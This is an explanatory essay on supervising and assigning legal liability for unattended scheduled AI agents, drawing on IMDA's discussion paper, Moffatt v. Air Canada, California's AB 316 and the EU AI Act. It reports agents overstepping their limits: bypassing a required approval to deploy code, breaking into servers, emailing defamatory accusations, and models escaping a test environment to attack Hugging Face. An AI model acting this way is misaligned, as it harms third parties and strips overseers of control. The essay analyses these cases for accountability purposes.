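The first two would need about 16 renewals a year, which would take her about 80 minutes at five minutes each. A forgotten agent could then send reminders for at most 31 days, or 1,488 half-hourly runs, whereas one with no expiry date could continue for years. An agent can still do plenty of harm in a month, so expiry can't replace a stop button or a limit on the number of emails.

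The main drawback of permission that must be renewed is that an important job can stop without anyone noticing. Suppose the person who renews an agent's permission to send payment reminders is in hospital from 28 March to 18 April and misses the renewal request. From 1 April the agent drafts reminders but sends none, and her phone shows no messages, just as it does when everyone has paid. If ten customers who each owe $2,000 pay only when reminded, the firm could be $20,000 short when wages are due.

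OpenClaw's designers had a similar worry about jobs that wait for approval. When a user agrees to turn a repeated request into a scheduled job, OpenClaw creates the job already switched on, because the scheduler reports a failing job but "nothing supervises a disabled job". The designers consider a job that silently never runs worse than one that runs and visibly fails. An expired job can go unnoticed in the same way unless something reports that it has stopped.

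The owner could ask for a warning a week before each authority ends and a notice to a colleague when it does. Ordinary software should send these messages, and the agent shouldn't be able to renew its own authority. The renewal request should show what the agent did in the past month, or she may approve it as automatically as programmers approve commands. In OpenClaw, she could probably build a simple version with a one-time job that runs an ordinary command to disable the reminders on 31 March.

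Some jobs should not expire. Missing a month of nightly backups of a firm's accounts could cost far more than running unnecessary backups for a year. The job's owner could leave it without an end date and have a separate program alert them if no new backup appears for two days.

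## Who is responsible for an unattended agent

Suppose that at 3am on a Saturday, while the owner is asleep, the small firm's agent finds that Harris still hasn't paid. It looks up three of his customers on his website and emails them that he doesn't pay his debts. The owner had told the agent to keep the firm's customers paying on time and had let it send emails without approval, but she never mentioned Harris's customers. One of the three cancels an order with Harris before she looks at her sent mail on Monday.

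Nobody ordered, reviewed or saw those emails, but Harris has lost money and will want someone held responsible. The agent can't be, because the law places liability on "people and institutions, not machines", according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*. Shavit and colleagues mention proposals to make agents legal persons with compulsory insurance, but a person or company would still have to pay the premiums.

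### What each party could have done

The table assumes that the owner runs OpenClaw on her own computer.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have prevented | What it could have stopped at 3am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the owner) | That the agent could email anyone all weekend | The emails, by limiting recipients or requiring approval | Nothing while she slept |
| User (in a larger firm, perhaps an employee who wrote the checklist) | That the checklist set no limits on chasing | Some of the risk, with a clearer task | Nothing, unless he was watching |
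| Model provider | How the model behaves when its authority is unclear | Some of the risk, through training and testing | The model calls, if its monitoring caught the text |
| Maker of the agent software | How the default settings work | Some of the risk, with stricter defaults | Nothing, because the program runs on her computer |
| Host (here, her mail provider) | That the account was writing to new addresses | Mass mailings, with sending limits, but probably not three emails | The account, if something had raised an alarm |
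| Outsiders (Harris and his customers) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If she used a dot instead, OpenAI would fill several of these roles and would be much better able to detect and stop the run than any one of OpenClaw's separate suppliers.

The meaning of "deployer" varies in this debate. Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for whoever builds and operates the agent, and "user" for the person who gives it a goal. In their terms, the owner of the small firm is mainly a user.

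### The case for holding the deployer responsible

One position is that the owner should answer for the emails because she chose to leave the agent running. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a Singapore government agency, sets out the views of more than 20 lawyers, officials and academics. It starts from the principle that people remain accountable for their actions when they use AI to act for them. Some members of the group went further and argued that, because everyone knows agents can behave unpredictably, anyone who develops, deploys or uses one might be taken to have accepted that risk.

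This has the advantage of giving Harris someone to go to. The owner also benefits when the agent collects her debts, and she can switch it off. Shavit and colleagues likewise want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but they don't insist that it be the person who started the agent.

But suppliers can use the same argument to pass every risk on to the owner. IMDA's group worried that each company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the whole burden fell on the end user, who usually has the least bargaining power. A warning that agents "may sometimes take unexpected actions" wouldn't have told her to protect Harris's customers.

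### The case for sharing responsibility

Another position is that responsibility should follow control. The European think tank interface proposes a scale on which responsibility begins to shift towards developers and integrators as agents become more autonomous. At the highest level, developers and providers bear more of the liability because the user has less control. *Position*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, similarly asks who is best able to prevent the harm.

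Makers can also influence an agent in ways its owner never sees. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has set it to favour shops that share their revenue. The user can hardly be held responsible for a preference hidden in the system prompt. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that companies which expect to pay for harm have a reason to look for it before release.

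In the 3am case, the model provider shaped the agent's judgement about what a debt collector may do, the software maker chose the defaults, and the owner allowed emails without approval. All three contributed, so each can easily blame the others. Shavit and colleagues make this point with the example of an agent that bought a plane ticket to Japan, where the airline too could have required a person's consent.

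A scale like interface's has a problem, because an owner can increase her agent's autonomy herself. If she turns off approvals, she has less control during the run, but she should remain just as responsible because she gave up that control deliberately. Her share of the responsibility should shrink if the maker hid a setting or the software ignored a limit she had set.

### Can a loss be nobody's fault?

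A third position is that sometimes no party can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous agent does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), a survey of 30 prominent agents, concluded that the industry's many layers can leave "no single entity" with clear responsibility. Kolt (2026) compares the problem with agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents, which make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale. An employer can discipline a clerk who writes to Harris's customers, but it is unclear how anyone would discipline a language model.

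IMDA's group tested the idea on a hypothetical case. Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask before it does anything sensitive. Her details are in an online document, but the company that hosts it is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the company's servers to get them. This causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

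Alice had given a sensible instruction, the hosting company had taken standard security measures, and the agent's supplier might have tested it properly. The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Proving that someone had been careless would also be hard, because the cause might lie in the training, the software or the prompt, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect why it acted.

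Others in the group thought the gap was smaller than it looked. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether a person could foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it came about. A firm that runs a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other users' accounts, but can expect that it might lose people money. By the same reasoning, the owner of the small firm could foresee that an agent chasing debts by email might damage somebody's reputation. Alice would have had more trouble foreseeing that a request to book a class could lead to a break-in.

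The gap therefore exists for some acts, but probably not for the 3am emails. Under the heading "technological exceptionalism", *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) discusses the wider view that AI is too unusual for existing liability rules. Most of IMDA's group thought existing principles could handle many cases, though victims would often struggle to prove their claims.

One remedy is strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A designated company could pay Harris first and then recover the money from others in the chain. Critics in the group objected that this would treat careful and careless companies alike, and could also make users less careful. Supporters replied that even careful companies release their agents knowing they are unpredictable. A compromise would cap the amount or apply the rule only to high-risk uses.

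### Why neglect matters more than a bad instruction

When an assistant does something harmful, the obvious place to look for a mistake is the request the user probably made a few minutes earlier. A heartbeat agent may instead be acting on an instruction that its owner wrote months ago and that was reasonable at the time. "Keep customers paying on time" would be a good instruction to an employee, but the agent acts on it in 128 runs over a single weekend, and its owner may never look at the results.

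An owner isn't neglectful just because she was asleep when her agent acted. Her mistake with the first emails to Harris's customers was letting the agent write to anyone without approval. If she finds the emails on Monday and changes nothing, and the agent does it again the next weekend, her main fault is neglect. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after its attack, which is troubling for the same reason, whatever the original instructions were.

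An owner's absence can also lead an agent to act without approval. IMDA's group heard of a real case in which an agent had fixed a software bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval and deployed the change to the live system. Such absences are ordinary, so the company needed either a deputy to approve changes or a block that the agent couldn't get around.

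#### How often should a deployer look?

IMDA's group recognised that constantly monitoring an agent would be a heavy burden on ordinary users. It suggested judging these users by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. A business might reasonably check routine work afterwards and require approval only for important decisions.

The earlier estimate of harm as r × t × c can be turned round to give a rough interval between checks:

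t = H / (r × c)

An owner should check her agent every H/(rc) days, where H is the most harm she will risk between checks, r is the number of harmful actions the agent could take per day, and c is the cost of each. Suppose the software limits the agent to ten reminders a day, and each wrong one costs her $10 of time to correct. If she will accept $200 of harm, she should check every two days. With a limit of five reminders a day, she could check every four days.

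If one email could cost Harris a $5,000 order, the same formula gives an interval of about six minutes, much shorter than the half hour between runs. Checking afterwards would be useless in that case, so the agent should need approval before it writes to anyone new.

Checks should also come early enough to undo a mistake. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week and negotiates a right to cancel them within that week. If the owner goes away for two weeks, she can either ask a colleague to do the checks or pause the job.

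#### What follows from a warning

A warning makes it much harder for the owner to claim that she couldn't have foreseen the harm. If Harris complains on Monday and she does nothing, she is letting the agent continue even though she knows what its next email might do. She doesn't have to accept that he is right, since a customer might invent a complaint to stop the reminders, and a competitor might invent one to disrupt her business. But pausing one job for a day while she checks would do little harm to her business.

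Outsiders may have trouble reaching the agent's owner. Shavit and colleagues ask how a third party can tell a user that her agent is causing harm, and when someone else may shut it down. A warning about a heartbeat agent may go to the mailbox that the agent manages. If Harris replies to the reminder, the agent could file his complaint under "payment disputes" before anyone reads it. The owner should give customers a phone number or an address that the agent can't use.

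### When owners credit the agent with the choice

*A Life of Its Own*, the November 2026 study of AI companions, includes interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own companion agents. Nine described theirs as a romantic partner. They understood the timers and prompts they had set up, but still credited the agent with whatever those settings did not determine.

One user had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website. She explained that she had programmed the agent to wake up, but what it did next was "something he decided at that moment". She had also connected an email tool so that the agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She saw this as respecting the agent's privacy, even though the letters went to real people.

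The women still kept some control, though enforced limits tended to come after something had gone wrong. One required confirmation before her agent spent money. Another restricted her agent to reading files after it changed some on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. A third asked for changes to a forum post in which her agent had revealed her occupation.

The study doesn't measure how much people blame the makers. One participant grew tired of Claude's repeated mistakes with tools and used GPT more. Another suspected that changes to the model had altered her companion's personality and set the system aside for a while. As customers, they could use the product less, but Harris doesn't have that option because the agent belongs to somebody else.

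An owner who tells Harris that "the agent decided to write" leaves out her own part in the emails. Her explanation is much like those of the ten women, though they all came from one social media platform and can't represent business owners. The researchers warn that results which developers, users and the model produce together may come to look like the agent's own decisions.

An inspection of the code behind twelve projects shows that the same complaint, such as an unwanted message, could point to different faults in different projects. If the companion app Miru sends an unwanted message, the developer's checks have missed a situation. In the assistant GAIA, the model may have failed to follow an instruction to stay quiet. The program dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes unless the text includes a marker for taking no action, so the message may result from the program's design.

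The researchers recommend that two things always remain open to inspection: what the agent records about its user and what it does that affects anyone else. The pen pals' letters belong to the second group. The researchers don't think owners must read everything.

### Finding the person behind an agent

Harris can find the small firm easily because the emails came from its address. He would have more trouble if the agent had posted its accusation from a new account under an invented name. The website would have the sign-up details, which might be false. The model provider would have payment records and the text of the calls it handled. OpenClaw's developers might have nothing, because the program runs on the owner's computer. If the owner divided the work among several model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, each would have records of only part of it, and Harris wouldn't know which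 ones to ask.

Skilled outsiders can sometimes use technical evidence to trace where agents are running. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced a large group of agents to an isolated environment on Tencent's cloud platform. Some of the agents identified themselves as Claude, but the investigators thought this was probably wrong, so an agent's account of who made it is poor evidence. A single agent on a home computer would leave much less evidence to follow.

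#### What the AI Agent Index found

Researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities compile the AI Agent Index. The newest edition covers 30 agents and, according to its *Further Details* page, describes the market on 31 December 2025. These findings are most relevant to tracing and supervision.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
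| Stable identification and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Web traffic that resembles a person's Chrome browser | 6 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents, so an agent may do better than its documentation suggests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies replied with substantive comments. The list also doesn't include the products most relevant here, OpenClaw, Gemini Spark and dots, because it predates them.

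Platforms that let businesses build agents generally leave it to those businesses to tell people they are dealing with an AI, so the owner of the small firm shouldn't assume that her software will tell Harris that.

A website that can't recognise an agent has no way to report a fault to whoever runs it. Some companies still defend agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser, which can act for its user, didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that such an assistant works "just like a human assistant" and that it may ignore a website's rules for automated visitors. Perplexity is right that people don't usually announce themselves to websites either.

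#### Identifiers, registration and platform duties

Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, much like a business registration, that links it to the person it acts for. The identifier would be optional in many situations, but a bank or a service that holds private data could refuse to deal with an agent without one.

ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the AI Agent Index that signs its web requests. According to the index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, every request carries a digital signature and names chatgpt.com as its source. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but the signature doesn't identify the user. In principle, someone harmed by the agent could take a complaint to OpenAI, which could look up the account. The user would stay anonymous to every website she visited, but OpenAI would hold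 a record that somebody could misuse or steal.

The owner of a self-hosted agent can avoid identifying herself by leaving out the signature, so the services the agent uses would have to do the checking. A code-sharing site could require every automated account to have a contact person, pass complaints on to that person and suspend the account if nobody replied. Shavit and colleagues suggest that companies that run agents, or the computers the agents run on, could bear some responsibility if they could have stopped serious harm and didn't. They also warn that these companies would need to know roughly what their customers' agents are doing, and that others could abuse the power to shut agents down.

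Rules that require people to register their agents are easy to evade. Someone who wants to harass a stranger can register under a false name or pretend there is no agent. Reid and colleagues point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, so an organisation that deploys one can't solve the problem alone. A compulsory register would also expose many harmless users while doing little to stop determined wrongdoers.

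A narrower requirement, that owners provide contact details, still seems worthwhile for agents that publish, make payments or contact strangers. It would work best where the problem is neglect, because a careless owner, unlike a malicious one, has little reason to use a false name. The details could stay private unless there was a serious complaint.

Few agent operators seem to disclose voluntarily who is responsible for their agents' decisions. For *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner (2026) searched for operations in which an agent held a continuing job, made decisions that mattered and left a record that outsiders could inspect. He found only a handful, and most didn't show who took responsibility when a decision went wrong. The search was informal, and Zinner runs such an operation himself, a newsletter called Future Shock. Its agent does much of the routine work, but Zinner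 decides what to publish and is accountable for it.

### A division of duties for a small firm

A firm with one agent can follow Zinner's example and name one person who is responsible for it. The suppliers have duties too, though the owner may have little power to enforce them.

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| The owner | Decide whom the agent may contact, check its sent mail every two days, and answer complaints the same working day |
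| A colleague | Know how to stop the agent, and take over checks and complaints when she is away |
| Whoever installs the software | Enforce the sending limits in code, install security updates and test the stop command |
| The software maker | Provide cautious defaults, and explain which limits the code enforces and which depend on the model |
| The model provider | Test how the model handles unclear authority, and publish the weaknesses it finds |
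| The mail provider | Limit unusual sending, and pass complaints to a person at the firm |

Harris has no duty to supervise someone else's agent. Every reminder he receives should be labeled as automated and include the owner's name and a phone number that she or her colleague answers.

When she finds the emails on Monday, she should pause the job and save the records before changing anything. She should ring Harris, write to his three customers herself to withdraw the accusation, and deal with his lost order without waiting to find out whether the model or the software was partly to blame. If either was, she can take that up with the supplier afterwards. Before restarting the job, she should limit it to the addresses of customers who owe her money.

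## What the law requires of deployers

Most of the law that applies to heartbeat agents predates the technology. Courts have generally treated automated systems as tools, so a dispute depends on what the person using the tool promised, knew or neglected to do. Legislators have also written rules specifically for AI, but as of early December 2026, few of those rules impose duties on an ordinary business that runs an agent.

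Suppose a furniture shop ends a 20%-off campaign on 14 November. The owner takes the banner off her website but forgets to delete the line in her agent's checklist that tells it to offer the discount to anyone who leaves a basket unpaid. At 3am on 28 November, the agent runs on schedule, finds that a customer called Maria has left a $1,500 sofa in her basket, and emails her the discount. Nobody at the shop sees the email. Whether the shop owes Maria $300 depends on what the email promised, what she did next and where the shop is.

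### Contracts that nobody reviewed

If the email contains a discount code that still works, Maria can enter it, pay $1,200 and receive an automatic confirmation. In most of the United States, the shop can't get out of that sale just by showing that no employee took part. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for electronic business. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person's review, which covers an ordinary checkout page as well as OpenClaw.

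Under the act's rules on automated transactions, which Minnesota adopted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two programs can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form a contract when the person freely does something that she knows, or has reason to know, will make the program complete the deal. Maria did that when she entered the code and paid.

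These rules remove only the objection that no human was involved. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the shop made an offer and on what terms. An advertisement to the public is usually an invitation to buy, but an email to one customer about one sofa at one price looks much more like an offer. The shop could argue that the price was a mistake, since a buyer generally can't hold a seller to a price that she knew or should have known was an error. Maria would have had reason to suspect an error if the price had been $12, but not when it was 20% off in late November, when many shops have sales.

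The act also gives an individual a right to undo certain errors she makes, such as ordering eleven sofas instead of one when the program gives her no chance to correct the mistake. A business whose own agent made the mistake has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

The shop could argue, more ambitiously, that the email wasn't its act at all. The act attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act, though almost any evidence can prove this. The drafters called an electronic agent a tool of whoever uses it in their commentary. They assumed that such programs would follow preset instructions, but foresaw that some might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt. The shop could say that a language model that revives a dead campaign is no longer a mere tool. That would be unconvincing here because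 the owner wrote the instruction herself. She would have a better case if a stranger had planted it, although a court might then ask why she let strangers' text reach an agent that could make offers.

New York has its own statute on electronic signatures, and the federal E-SIGN Act applies there too. Under E-SIGN, a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The result for Maria would probably be the same.

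### A chatbot's promise in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Now suppose the agent's email tells Maria to pay the full price and claim 20% back afterwards. She pays $1,500, and the owner refuses the claim because the campaign is over. These facts are close to those in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While booking flights to Toronto and back, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt applied within a week of the death. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon, but it wouldn't refund the difference between the regular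 and bereavement fares.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a separate claim from breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer. It was careless because it had not taken reasonable steps to make the chatbot accurate.

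Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page of a website against another.

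Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the bereavement fare. The tribunal awarded him the C$650.88 difference, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Maria would have to prove similar points. If she would have bought the sofa at full price anyway, the email probably didn't cost her anything, but the basket she had left unpaid suggests that the discount changed her mind. A notice on the shop's website that the campaign had ended wouldn't necessarily protect the owner, since a correct web page didn't protect Air Canada. An earlier email to Maria announcing the end of the sale would help more, because it would make it less reasonable for her to rely on the later one.

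The decision has limited authority because, as Business Law Today points out, it didn't come from a court and other judges don't have to follow it. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether well-drafted terms could have protected it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman describes the case as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Applying it to Maria's email would take one more step, because the chatbot answered a question, while the shop's agent wrote without being asked. That difference is unlikely to help the shop, because it chose to use an agent that starts conversations.

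### Foreseeability and reasonable supervision

Negligence law also protects people who have no contract with the deployer. They must generally prove that the deployer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In California, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Courts often reject ordinary negligence claims for purely financial loss, so Maria would do better to claim misrepresentation, though how careful the shop was would matter to either claim.

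The owner can hardly call the email to Maria unforeseeable, because a heartbeat agent is meant to act on saved instructions and the instruction behind the email was still in its checklist. The owner would have a stronger defence if the agent had invented a 60% discount, especially if it had handled similar work for months without inventing anything.

How much supervision is reasonable is a harder question. American judges sometimes approach it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if

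B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a leftover instruction will mislead customers before anyone notices, and that 20 of them would then lose $300 each. P × L is 0.05 × $6,000, or $300. Deleting the instruction when the campaign ends costs the owner perhaps $5 of her time, so leaving it there is careless. Paying someone $150 a night to watch the agent for two weeks would cost $2,100, so on these figures the law wouldn't require it.

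Courts seldom have such numbers, and many never use the formula. The barge case is still a useful comparison because the barge was also left unattended, for 21 hours. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, but he did not decide what the owner had to do at night. By the same reasoning, the shop's owner could sleep through the 3am run but should have checked the sent mail at some point in two weeks.

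### What AB 316 bars and what it leaves to prove

In California, a deployer sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI can no longer argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). This rule comes from the state's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

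The bill's author linked it to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). But the bill's wording is broad enough to cover a shop's sales agent, and it has no exception for private individuals.

AB 316 creates no new legal claim, so Maria would still have to prove negligence or misrepresentation. The shop could still make most of its arguments.

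| What the shop might argue | Does AB 316 bar it? |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the email by itself | Yes |
| A careful owner couldn't have foreseen the email | No |
| Maria would have bought the sofa at full price anyway | No |
| Maria knew that the campaign was over | No |
| The owner deleted the instruction, but a faulty update from the software maker restored it | No |

A shop can no longer defend itself by arguing that its agent acted alone. It can still argue that it had no reason to expect a stray offer because the agent had run for six months without making one, since the statute expressly preserves evidence about causation and foreseeability. The state Senate added amendments in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The two arguments can rest on much of the same evidence, so courts will have to separate claims about the agent's independence from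 claims about what its owner could have known. Defendants will probably present arguments about independence as arguments about foreseeability.

AB 316 matters most against a deployer whose only explanation would have been that the agent acted independently. The owner is in that position if she did nothing to end the campaign inside the agent and never checked its mail.

### California's suit against OpenAI

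On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case will test what a company should foresee about its agents. OpenAI was evaluating the models itself and no customer had deployed them. The reports don't suggest that a heartbeat started the attack.

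California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested its models. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

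Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports two more allegations relevant to foreseeability: that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment before they attacked Hugging Face.

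OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This could help its case by suggesting that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it could also hurt, because a problem that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. OpenAI also called the incident "unprecedented", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An unprecedented incident can still be foreseeable, so much will depend on how specifically the court defines the danger. OpenAI may not have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it isolated the models, so it evidently knew that a capable model might try to leave a test environment.

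OpenAI has also described the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". If Hugging Face sued for its own losses under California law, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using the lack of human direction as a defence. It is less clear whether AB 316 applies to the state's suit, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff.

California's complaint cites more than 80 occasions, reported by OpenAI itself, on which the company lost control of agents during testing. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but the court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. Even so, the state's other demands probably matter more. It wants the court to order changes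 in OpenAI's testing and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

No court has ruled on any of this. Even a clear win for California would not directly set a standard for a furniture shop, because unfair competition and public nuisance have different legal tests from negligence. But the court's reasoning about warnings could influence later cases. If OpenAI is held liable for missing warning signs, a customer's lawyer will look for signs that the shop missed in its sent mail from 14 to 28 November.

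### State laws for large developers

Two state laws often mentioned in news about AI safety don't apply to the shop. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most powerful models and places the heaviest duties on those earning more than $500 million a year. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

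Renting a model from one of these companies doesn't make a business a developer. The business may benefit indirectly if the published frameworks describe weaknesses that matter for its use. But a deployer who could easily have read about a weakness will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

### The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer

If the shop were in Lyon, the European Union's AI Act would also apply to it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The shop would qualify because it uses the agent for business.

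The owner might also be a provider, which would give her more duties. A provider is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, which can be for their own use. She wouldn't become a provider by subscribing to dots, but she might by building her own sales agent from OpenClaw and a rented model, depending on how much of that work counts as development.

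An ordinary deployer has few duties under the act today. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act and softened its rule on AI literacy. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The shop could sensibly start with a short written guide on how to end a campaign inside the agent.

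Rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system have applied since 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act places this duty mainly on the provider, who has to design the system so that people know. The duty wouldn't have prevented the email to Maria, which could have been labelled as automated and still offered an expired discount.

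### Oversight, monitoring and logs for high-risk systems

The act's stronger duties for deployers cover only high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products like medical devices. An agent that emails discounts to a shop's customers almost certainly isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop also let it assess whether individual customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

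European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text of the deployer's duties. The table applies the main ones to the instalment plan.

| Duty | What it would mean for the shop |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | If the instructions call for a person to confirm each refusal, the agent can't send refusals overnight |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Somebody who understands the agent must be able to overrule it and switch it off |
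| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk even when used as instructed | The owner stops the credit checks and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| Report a serious incident immediately | The owner first tells the provider, for example if the agent has unlawfully discriminated against applicants |
| Keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months | OpenClaw's default of seven days for run history would be far too short |
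| Tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them | Applicants learn that an AI system is assessing them |

The article doesn't explicitly require a person to be awake whenever the system runs. Deployers may decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. Much therefore depends on the provider's instructions, and a provider that wants to limit its own liability has a reason to demand close supervision. A shop could buy an agent that the provider sells for overnight work but whose instructions make unattended use a breach.

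These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

Some systems will stay exempt after those dates. If a provider lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, other units of the same type can remain in use without meeting the new duties until someone significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agent software changes so often that the exemption may not last long. It isn't obvious which updates will count as significant, but replacing the model inside an agent seems likely to.

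The regulation barely mentions agents. It lists "agentic AI" as an emerging technology in the codes that certification bodies use to describe which technologies they can assess, but this listing creates no duties for someone who leaves an agent running. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how Article 26 works, and it would be useful if they clearly explained how the article applies to unattended runs. For now, IMDA's discussion paper may be the most detailed official treatment of such agents, but it isn't a set of rules.

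### Why a hobbyist may escape

A private person who runs an agent for fun has almost no duties under the AI Act. Suppose a record collector in Lyon, with no business, uses an agent to write to other collectors about swaps, and it keeps messaging one of them for two weeks after he has refused. The agent's owner isn't legally a deployer, and a separate clause exempts people using AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The owner would have no duty under the act to supervise the agent or keep its logs, even after December 2027.

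The law firm Freshfields likewise reads the act as strictly limiting the term "deployer" to professional use. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, part of the act's explanatory introduction, says that using a system "may affect persons other than the deployer", but it repeats the exclusion of non-professional use.

A hobbyist's software may be exempt too. The act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a practice it prohibits or are subject to its transparency rules. OpenClaw is open-source, so its makers may also have few duties under the act.

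The operator of MJ Rathbun called the agent a social experiment. If a private person in the EU ran a similar agent for no professional purpose, the AI Act's duties for deployers probably wouldn't apply to that person, although the agent could harm a stranger as much as a company's agent could. This exclusion makes much more sense for an agent that sorts someone's holiday photographs than for one that publishes articles or writes to people who never agreed to deal with it.

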